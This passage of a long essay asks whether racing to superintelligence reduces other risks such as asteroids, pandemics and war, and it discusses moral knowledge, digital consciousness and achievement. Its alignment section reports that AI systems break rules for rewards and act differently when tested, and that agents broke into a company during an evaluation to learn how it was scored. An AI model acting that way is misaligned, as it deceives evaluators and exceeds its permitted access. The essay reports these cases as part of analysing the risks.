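and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). The speed of progress is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the time spent at every level and halves *X*. Suppose that at the present speed people would spend 100 years at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, then 50 years at 0.4 per cent, and would be safe after that. *X* is 0.1 + 0.2, which gives a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe. At double speed the dangerous period starts 50 years sooner, but the total chance of catastrophe falls to 14 per cent.

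This leaves out the risk of experiments that might go wrong. If that risk per year rises in proportion to the speed of research, hurrying only brings the same experiments forward, and their total risk stays the same. The risk per year could also rise faster than that, because hurried researchers have less time to learn from one experiment before trying the next. The best speed is then finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any risk that accumulates over time, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

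For example, let *g* be the speed of progress, with 1 as the present speed, and let total risk be *X* = 0.3/*g* + 0.075*g*. The chance of catastrophe is 31 per cent at the present speed, 26 per cent at double speed, and 31 per cent again at four times the present speed.

Wealth may also make people more careful. As people get richer, consuming more matters less to them and staying alive matters more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models by Charles Jones and by Aschenbrenner alone in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety, and a rich enough society shifts towards safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth can raise the yearly risk but lower the total risk, because people become rich enough to shift towards safety sooner. His early paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, finds that the outcome depends on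 whether risk falls, rises or rises very rapidly as the economy grows.

These results depend on conditions that a race to superintelligence may not meet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the claim for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike. Speeding up AI alone is not neutral. Technology must also lead to a safe state eventually, since otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and policymakers must care about long-term survival. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early model, a commenter objects that even rich countries may fund dangerous technology because they fear being conquered.

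### Choosing what to speed up

If neutral acceleration can be safer, favouring protective technologies should be safer still. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, he wanted to see more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

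He put superintelligence on the list of technologies to promote. Nielsen suspects few people would do so today, and wonders how much such lists depend on what people happen to worry about. In 2002, people talked more about nanotechnology than about AI. Yet Nielsen is also coming to think that using superintelligence for protection may prove essential, which he calls "an unsettling prospect".

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles sounds defensive, but a country that has one can attack first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Someone could also misjudge an AI system that finds software weaknesses, since its owner can repair them or exploit them.

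Bostrom also doubted that bans could hold back a technology with large commercial potential, because a single breach might be fatal. Nielsen answers that the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar either, but he still finds them useful. He mentions ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks copying ASML's technology might take well over a decade. A delay that long could change which technology comes first.

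### Asteroids and pandemics

Asteroids are the easiest threat for intelligence to deal with, because they don't respond to what we do. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can predict its path decades ahead. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its 12-hour orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. A push of two centimetres a second, ten years before a collision, would move an asteroid by roughly the radius of the Earth. So the main task is to find asteroids early, which takes telescopes and years of watching.

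In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. A superintelligence could probably design better telescopes or spacecraft to help prevent one, but removing that risk completely would not justify adding even two in a million to the risk from AI. People can also reduce the asteroid and comet risk directly, at comparatively little cost.

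Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics was about 1 in 30, which is a much better reason to want help. But this threat can adapt, because attackers can use AI too. Suppose that every group able to make a pandemic weapon has a one in a thousand chance of releasing one in a given year. With 10 such groups, the chance of an attack that year is about 1 per cent. If AI makes the skills so common that there are 1,000 groups, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. Attackers also need time to grow and test their pathogens, but they only have to succeed once.

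Defenders have to protect everyone, and most of that work is physical. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. Trials, manufacturing and approval lasted until December, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. A superintelligence could have saved at most two days on the design. It might have saved more on the factories and trials, but some of the delay was procedural. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place nearly a month after the company announced its results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' notice.

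When infections double every three days, a month's delay can multiply them about a thousandfold. The best defences are therefore those that already exist when the outbreak starts. Good masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has designed yet, and governments can pay for both now. Like bed nets, they protect people during what may be the most dangerous years, before AI can make such measures unnecessary.

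An aligned AI could help attackers as well as defenders. If it follows the intentions of someone who wants to seize power or kill people, alignment makes it more dangerous, because an AI that ignored orders would be of little use in a planned attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think methods that avoid this are possible in principle. Nielsen adds that building one AI that respects human values does not change the AI systems that an enemy builds. Protection also requires someone to decide who may use the AI and for what, and to enforce the decision.

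### War and treaties

Rivals often fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each 10. If both think the first country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the first expects to gain 50 from fighting and the second expects to gain 30. Both would then prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 to war. But if each country thinks its own chance of winning is 70 per cent, each demands at least 60, and no division of the territory can satisfy both.

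An AI that both sides trusted could give them the same well-founded estimate of the odds and search for deals that human diplomats had missed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that advanced AI might reduce misunderstandings, help to monitor arms control and make commitments binding. But they think it could also make the odds harder to estimate. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two countries could each believe that their own AI gives them the advantage.

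Two countries that agree on today's odds may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose the first country's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent next year. It could then demand at least 80 and break any deal it had signed, leaving the second country with 20 at most. The second would do better to fight now, when it can expect 30. A treaty can prevent this only if the second country can check that its rival is keeping its promises, and can respond in time if it isn't.

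AI could help with some of the checking by searching every satellite photograph for signs of new data centres, or by examining a secret site and reporting only whether the country was within the agreed limit. Each side would still have to let the AI inspector in and be sure that the other had not tampered with it. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each country could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not restarted when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and better analysis would not have reopened the sites.

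Both countries would need even more trust in an AI that could make a promise binding, for instance by controlling weapons without either government being able to override it. They would need to know that it was aligned, and with what. If one of them had built it, the other would have good reason to refuse the arrangement.

The race to build superintelligence could cause the kind of war that superintelligence is meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might attack rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, and that competition over AI could worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But they also say that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. The danger would be greater if one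 side's AI were visibly improving itself.

Speed makes a crisis harder to manage even if nobody wants a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". AI advisers could help leaders think faster, but the leaders would still need time to understand the advice and talk to each other.

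### Why alignment is the exception

An aligned superintelligence could help with asteroids, pandemics and wars, but it can't help align the first superintelligence. In the comparison of routes, *A* is the number of years until an aligned superintelligence exists, so it already includes the time people need to solve alignment. Tallinn's argument that safe AI could deal with biological risk also depends on somebody making AI safe first.

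In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests asking a superintelligence to work out what people mean by a request, or what they would value if they had thought about it for a very long time. Its designers would then not have to define every goal in detail. But they would first have to make the system willing to answer honestly and act on the answer, so Bostrom says that choosing its first goal is "of the utmost importance". He argues that a system with a friendly goal would not choose to give it up, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. It could also help to align its successors.

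Many people reply that earlier, weaker AI could do much of the research. This has become more plausible since 2025, because AI systems now write code, prove theorems and run long searches with little supervision, and alignment researchers need all three abilities. A system too weak to overpower anyone might still run thousands of experiments on how other systems behave.

The results of alignment research are hard to check. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but no program can confirm that an AI will remain aligned once it is powerful enough to resist correction. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to get rewards, can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. METR's investigation found that the attack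 seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Systems like these might produce alignment research that reviewers rate highly even though it is wrong.

Producing more alignment research does not by itself make approved methods more likely to work. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 proposed methods would work, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. They approve about 4.5 good methods and 9.5 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the approved methods fail. Ten times as many proposals would leave that share unchanged. If reviewers instead approved only 1 per cent of the bad ones, about five-sixths of the approved methods would work. AI might help most by finding flaws in proposals, particularly if people can confirm a flaw more easily than the safety of a method.

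Alignment research also has to keep up with research that makes AI more capable. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment would take 20 years and superintelligence 10. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, superintelligence arrives after two and a half years and alignment after five, which is still too late. If AI makes alignment research four times as fast and capability research only twice as fast, both take five years.

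Moving resources from capabilities to alignment may cause less delay than one would expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for a model in which research resources grow exponentially:

e^(γ*t*) − 1 = *M*(e^(γ*t*₀) − 1).

Here *t*₀ is the time until a milestone under the original plan, and *t* is the time until the same milestone under the new plan. In the simplest case, γ is the growth rate of resources, and *M* is the old share for capabilities divided by the new one. If resources double every year and the milestone is five years away, halving the share for capabilities delays it by just under a year. If alignment started with a tenth of the resources and received everything taken from capabilities, its share would rise from 10 to 55 per cent.

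Weaker AI can therefore probably do much of alignment research, especially the coding, the experiments and the search for flaws. Whether it can do enough depends on how well people can check its work before they build a system that is too dangerous to get wrong. The plan also requires companies to use their best systems for alignment when they could use them to get ahead of competitors.

### Preparation that can't wait for superintelligence

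People have to work on other problems besides alignment before superintelligence arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects the view that everything depends on alignment and that an aligned superintelligence would solve the rest. Some dangers, such as new weapons, may come before superintelligence does. Some useful measures also take a long time to carry out, whoever designs them. A government that wants spare vaccine factories in five years may have to start building before it has a superintelligence to advise it.

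Other preparations affect who gets the help and how soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI, and to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no small group controls them. If one company or government had sole control of an aligned superintelligence, everyone else would rely on its owners to share the protection.

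Countries may be able to agree to share power only before they know which of them will lead. Until then, each has a reason to accept limits on the winner, because it might lose. A country that is already far ahead has much less reason to agree.

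## Moral knowledge and unknown goods

Countries could agree to share a superintelligence without agreeing on what to use it for. People who hold the boldest version of the argument would ask the superintelligence what to pursue, because they expect it to find out what is worth having as well as how to get it, and perhaps to discover goods that nobody has thought of.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", meaning to the extent that moral questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reveal. If they do, ethics looks a lot like mathematics, and intelligence could speed up nearly all of the work. Philosophers have argued about the good life for some 2,500 years and still disagree, so even a superintelligence built a century from now might settle the question before they do.

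Whatever morality is, a superintelligence could help settle some moral arguments. Many are partly about facts, such as whether long prison sentences deter crime, and a superintelligence would be better at predicting a policy's effects. People who share an aim could then stop arguing about the means. But a superintelligence could correct their aims only if some aims are better than others, and philosophers disagree about what would make them better.

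### Moral facts that don't depend on us

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted realism or leaned towards it. About 26 per cent rejected it or leaned against it.

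If moral realists are right, a superintelligence could work out what a moral principle implies in cases no philosopher has considered. It could also find contradictions between principles and explain why some intuitions are unreliable, such as the feeling that a thousand deaths are hardly worse than a hundred.

It would still need somewhere to start. No instrument detects wrongness, so philosophers test their principles against judgements about particular cases, and an AI trained on human writing would begin with the same judgements. If these all share an error *b*, and also vary at random with variance σ², the average of *n* independent judgements has an expected squared error of

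*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Collecting more judgements shrinks the random error but not the shared error, *b*. To detect the shared error, the AI would need some other clue, such as a judgement being convenient for the people who hold it.

Whole societies have often shared moral errors. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, with two essays co-written by Fin Moorhouse) points out that most people since the beginning of farming have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments. These wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. An AI that faithfully refined the average opinion of such a society could have produced a more sophisticated defence of slavery.

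Two superintelligences that began with different moral judgements would agree only if the arguments were strong enough to overcome the difference. Mathematicians who accept the same axioms have to accept the same theorems, but someone who starts from other axioms does not. A moral realist can reply that one of the machines is mistaken, which may be true, but we would still need a way to work out which one.

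The moral truth might also be unwelcome. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. If this view is correct, matter should be arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are a poor arrangement. A superintelligence that did what was best would therefore take us apart. Bostrom suggested using almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for people and other animals. Most people would probably want their AI to insist on keeping at least the Milky Way, so an AI aligned with human intentions might refuse to do what was morally best.

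### What people would want after long reflection

On another account, what is good depends on the attitudes people would have if they knew more and thought better. Bostrom's suggestion that we ask a superintelligence what we would value after very long thought fits this account. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a more detailed proposal of the same kind.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. He wants an AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they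 were. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky uses the case of Fred, who decides to murder Steve, to show why the wish to be a better person matters. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

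More intelligence would help a great deal, because the task is to predict what particular people would think. But the AI would also need detailed knowledge of those people, perhaps a complete record of the state of their brains, and a rule for improving them that specifies how long they reflect, what they read first and whom they talk to. These choices can change the result. A young man choosing between a monastery and the army might, ten years later, be glad of whichever he chose and think the other would have wasted his life. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread", and accepts that different futures of the same person would probably design different AIs.

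Yudkowsky's plan doesn't settle disagreements by majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. When the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down. These precautions make the plan less dangerous, but they also mean it might produce very little guidance. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the plan's main problems that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a first instruction for an AI with a description of a good place to live.

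Goods that nobody has thought of are a particular problem for this account. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to invent technologies we are still "clueless" about, but an unknown technology may serve a familiar purpose, such as health. An unknown good is something valuable in itself that people can't yet appreciate, just as someone who has never heard a sound can't judge a symphony. A superintelligence might give volunteers a new sense or emotion and ask what they thought of it.

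John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test in the nineteenth century, when he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. But whatever lets the volunteers enjoy the new thing may also change their judgement. A drug that made everything seem profound would win every comparison. To exclude it, the AI needs to know whether a change improves people's judgement or only alters it, and it can't learn this from the volunteers' enthusiasm.

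People may also be unable to say what they want the AI to look for. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a true superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to obey. Ants with obedient human servants could ask for sugar but could hardly ask for antibiotics.

### If there are no moral facts

Some philosophers think there are no moral facts. If they are right, a superintelligence could tell people what their aims imply and where they conflict, but it could not show that one consistent set of aims was better than another.

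Moral argument would still have a point if moral realism were false. Häggström is highly sceptical of moral realism but says he discusses ethical positions almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the usual realist picture but is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stamp on babies. MacAskill thinks most of his argument holds without realism, because someone who doesn't believe in a correct morality can still care about the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection. She would ask an AI much the same questions as a realist would, without expecting other people to reach the same conclusions through reflection.

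When reflection leads people in different directions, the AI can still help them bargain. If one group wants distant galaxies full of happy minds and another wants to preserve its way of life on Earth, each can have almost everything it wants. If both want the same galaxies for different purposes, they can each take half. A superintelligence that found such deals would help people live with their disagreement, which could be extremely valuable even if nobody discovered any moral truth.

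### Answers that nobody can check

Long disagreement among very able people is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that ethics has no discoverable answers. Very able people also failed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for about 90 years. Unlike ethicists, however, mathematicians agree on what would count as a solution, and a computer can check the steps.

A computer can check some steps in ethical arguments too. A famous argument in population ethics, which compares groups of different sizes, uses three possible worlds. The numbers measure each person's lifetime wellbeing, and a life above zero is worth living. The last two columns give each world's value, in billions, on two of the theories that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, while a critical-level view adds up how far each life is above or below some positive level, here 5.

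| World | People and wellbeing | Total view | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 950 |
| B | The same 10 billion at 101, plus 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 | −3,000 |
| C | The same 1,000 billion people as in B, all at 3 | 3,000 | −2,000 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. If both judgments are right, C should be better than A. But in C everyone's life is barely worth living, and most people find it hard to believe that C is better than the ten billion excellent lives in A.

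A proof checker could quickly confirm that the conclusion follows, but it couldn't determine whether to accept the conclusion or reject one of the steps. Supporters of the total view accept C. Supporters of the critical level reject the move from A to B, and have to explain how adding happy people while benefiting everyone else made things worse. Philosophers have known about the puzzle since the 1980s without finding an answer that satisfies everyone. A superintelligence might find one, but people would have to judge it by the same intuitions that create the puzzle.

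This makes it hard to train an AI to do philosophy well. As with alignment research, an AI rewarded for convincing answers may learn only to be convincing. One partial test would be to train an AI only on texts written before 1700 and ask it about slavery. If it concluded that slavery was wrong, although nearly all its sources accepted the practice, its doubts about our own society would deserve more attention. But developers could pass such a test by adjusting the system until it gave the answer they already knew, which wouldn't show that it could answer the more interesting questions they haven't settled.

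### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even an AI with perfect moral knowledge might not act on it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suspect that people often tacitly assume a more capable machine will be a more moral one. The best-known reason to doubt this is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) defined it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, which an agent can use to cure malaria or to count grains of sand.

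The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, such as an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for fearing AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum summary by one of them, gives the argument's two premises: that superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think the first premise needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics and goals, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for the narrower skill of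 achieving whatever goal one already has. In their view, a generally intelligent machine that wanted to make paperclips could ask whether they were worth making, and would see that they were not worth killing everyone for.

Häggström agrees that a paperclip-maximizing AI could question its goal, but it would judge the answer by the number of paperclips. It would therefore nearly always keep that goal, just as Bostrom expected a friendly AI to stay friendly. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees because this results in more paperclips.

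Dung accepts that his reasoning would fail if three things were all true: objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any agent that learns them must act on them. Internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate people. In a survey Dung cites, 41 per cent of the specialists leaned towards internalism and 65 per cent towards moral realism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to reject internalism.

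Dung argues that even internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them, would give little protection. Internalists know that some people can write excellent ethics papers and feel no pull to behave well, but they say that such people don't sincerely judge anything to be wrong. They would have to say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

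He also finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in how people build AI. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward and the system gets better at obtaining it, so they can train the same kind of system to pursue very different things. But he leaves open whether training with any reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. If not, the need for those abilities would put some limits on its goals.

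Even if the AI is aligned, people could ask it for the truth about ethics and then not care enough to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that future leaders might have the right moral beliefs and still act out of self-interest.

### Is a digital mind conscious?

Digital minds could eventually far outnumber people. If they are conscious and people treat them as property, the result could be slavery on an enormous scale. But a galaxy full of programs that seem happy might contain no happiness if the programs aren't conscious.

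Imagine engineers scan a woman's brain and run an exact copy of its workings on a computer. The copy remembers her childhood and says it feels fine. Functionalists think consciousness depends on what a system computes, so they would believe the copy. Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, think consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On their theory, an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness even when it simulates a brain perfectly.

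Both sides expect the copy to say the same words, so what it says can't be evidence for either theory. When two theories in physics fit the existing measurements, a bigger collider might show which is right. It isn't clear what anyone could build to settle this disagreement, because inspecting the program would only confirm that it performs the computation both sides already agree on.

Experiments on people can help test theories of consciousness. In a 2025 *Nature* study planned jointly by supporters of integrated information theory and a rival theory, the results went against important predictions of both. A superintelligence could design better studies and learn more from the data. But researchers usually rely on what people say about their experiences, and everyone they study has a brain made of living cells. They can learn which brain processes accompany experience without learning whether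 the same processes would produce it in silicon.

The philosopher David Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send identical signals. She would still say that the sky looked bright blue, since the signals to her mouth would be the same. If her experience were fading, she would be completely wrong about it even though she was thinking normally, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. His argument is a good reason to take the copy seriously, but performing the surgery would add no evidence because both sides already know what she would say.

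A superintelligence might think of a better argument, or show that the question is confused by fully explaining why people say they are conscious. If it is a digital mind, it is not quite a neutral expert. It may also have learned to talk about experience from human writing, or to deny having any because its developers preferred that.

Whether digital minds can be conscious would matter to large decisions even while the answer was uncertain. By Bostrom's 2003 estimates, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ digital minds at once but only 10²³ biological people. Someone who only counted expected conscious lives would choose digital minds even if she thought the chance that they were conscious was one in a million, since the expected number would still be 10³². By her own estimate, the supercluster would then almost certainly contain no conscious digital minds. Most people would want a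 better answer before deciding, and would have good reason to wait.

### How much alignment would secure

People who work on alignment disagree about how much would be left to do once they succeeded. In 2022 Nate Soares put the chance of a "strong utopia" at about 100 per cent if people solve all the problems of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. He meant a future that achieves at least 95 per cent of its potential value.

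MacAskill is much less confident about the future that follows survival. In an illustration close to his own views, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but the future is then only a tenth as good as it could be. The expected value is 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

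The two estimates are compatible, because Soares assumes that people succeed in aiming AI at their ideals and MacAskill assumes only that they survive. For example, if 8 per cent of surviving civilisations aimed AI successfully and achieved 95 per cent of their potential, and the rest achieved 2 per cent, the average would be about 9 per cent. Soares's estimate also depends heavily on his assumption, because if an AI really pursues what we would ideally want, and is powerful enough to get it, a very good result follows almost by definition.

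They disagree more about what usually happens when people fall short of that aim. Soares expects a superintelligence that doesn't share people's ideals to destroy them, most likely leaving a universe with little or no consciousness. On that view, there are few mediocre futures to improve. But he allows for a stage in which people use a limited AI to stop others from building dangerous ones, and then take as long as they need to consider their ideals.

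MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a comfortable civilisation could easily miss most of what matters. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and little suffering. It could still be far too small, if more good lives make the world better, or it could mistreat its digital minds. Its people might misjudge whether bliss is all that matters, and so wrongly fill it with blissful machines or wrongly pursue friendship and art instead. Whoever first claimed the resources of space might waste them. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of such factors. A future that scored 60 per cent on each of four factors would have 13 per cent of the maximum value, and one that scored 100 per cent on three but 5 per cent on the fourth would have only 5 per cent.

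The way they measure value makes this conclusion hard to accept. By their definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. If the common-sense utopia were worth a tenth of the best future, we should hope for an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction rather than the utopia for certain. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for a gamble doesn't mean it would be right to take it. Many readers will think that a measure with this result is mistaken. But someone who rejects it can still worry about slavery among digital minds, which could make a rich and peaceful civilisation terrible on almost any view.

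Ordinary alignment doesn't remove this worry. An AI that does what its users ask will help them run their companies and settle other planets, and will do philosophy if someone asks. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and distributions of power might become locked in during the coming century. Moral knowledge that arrived afterwards could come too late to help much. It therefore matters whether people learn enough before they make decisions they can't reverse, and they can improve their chances by delaying those decisions as well as by learning faster. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) includes both approaches. It proposes making commitments about space explicitly temporary and using AI to help people deliberate, though it presents its proposals as ideas that nobody has examined in depth.

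MacAskill would prefer to aim for what he calls "viatopia" rather than any particular utopia. Viatopia is a society with little existential risk, many moral outlooks and careful ways of making large decisions, from which people could find their way to something better. Soares would probably welcome it if his limited AI led to much of this. People can also work towards viatopia now, without first finding out which of them is right about ethics.

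### Taking a machine's word for it

Suppose a superintelligence announces a surprising moral conclusion and nobody can follow its reasons. People often accept facts on trust. For example, a patient can reasonably take a pill because her doctor recommends it, without studying pharmacology first.

Many philosophers think that relying on someone else's word is different when the question is moral. Alison Hills describes a woman who stops eating meat only because a friend she trusts tells her it is wrong. If the friend is right, the woman may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. She couldn't say whether the same reason applied to oysters, or explain herself to her children. She also gets little credit for the insight, which was her friend's. These are real losses, but they seem worth accepting if the alternative is to go on doing something terrible.

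The more serious difficulty is knowing when to trust the AI adviser, which depends heavily, as with reviewers of alignment research, on how often it approves something false. Suppose that a person gives a strange moral claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, and that the AI endorses 90 per cent of true claims. Its endorsement should raise her confidence to about 90 per cent if it endorses one false claim in a thousand, but only to about 8 per cent if it endorses one in ten. Nobody has a list of correct moral answers from which to work out the AI's error rate, whereas people can learn over time how often doctors are wrong by seeing whether their patients get better. Agreement between several AIs would help only if their developers had trained them on different judgements, because otherwise they might all make the same mistake.

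Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of conclusion: those a person would accept as soon as someone explained them, those she would accept only after long education, and those that would baffle her. When one human helps another, he thinks the helper should keep to the first kind. If the other person has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because he thinks people are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good.

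He would let a superintelligence go further, but would require much more certainty before it told people to do something they couldn't understand than before it told them to stop doing something. In his example, our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp. That is a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them.

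The rule works well when stopping would sacrifice little. If people heeded a superintelligence's warning not to settle other galaxies until they had thought for another century, they would lose about one part in 55 million of the galaxies within reach. But the rule works less well when people already depend on what they are told to stop. A country whose factories, hospitals and schools all ran on digital minds would find it very expensive to free those minds, and might have to decide whether to do so based on an argument that none of its citizens could follow.

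## Achievement, self-government and irreplaceable things

A country that freed its digital minds because a superintelligence told it to might be doing the right thing, but its citizens would not have worked out for themselves why it was right. That is a serious loss when a good is constitutive, meaning that part of its value lies in how it came about or who brought it about.

Goods of this kind are easy to confuse with goods that merely take a long time to produce. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that a machine delivers the result tonight, safely and at no cost, and then ask what is missing. Children who receive a malaria vaccine produced this way miss nothing, and a drug trial that took a week instead of three years would be a better trial, as long as it was equally reliable. But a runner who is driven to the finishing line of a marathon gains nothing, because she hasn't run the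 race.

### The climb and the helicopter

Suppose a helicopter carries a mountaineer to a summit. She has the view and the photograph, but she hasn't climbed the mountain. The philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game, which Thomas Hurka sets out in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, explains what she lacks. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and the players accept the rules because they make the game possible. A climber who accepts such rules would turn down the helicopter, but a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine would gladly take one, so he is not playing a game.

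Hurka thinks good games are valuable largely because they are difficult, and he offers a simple way to score difficult activities. Each goal a person achieves through skill scores one point, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. A climb with one main goal, two intermediate goals and two smaller steps towards each of those scores 17, with 7 for the main goal, 3 for each intermediate goal and 1 for each small step. Seven unrelated successes score only 7. If a robot took over the four small steps and only the climber's own successes counted, her score would fall from 17 to 5. Hurka calls the model artificial, and it probably exaggerates this loss, because a guide who boils the water barely diminishes a climb. But help can clearly diminish an achievement even if the climber takes the last step herself. She could make up for it by using the time and energy she saved to try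 a harder mountain.

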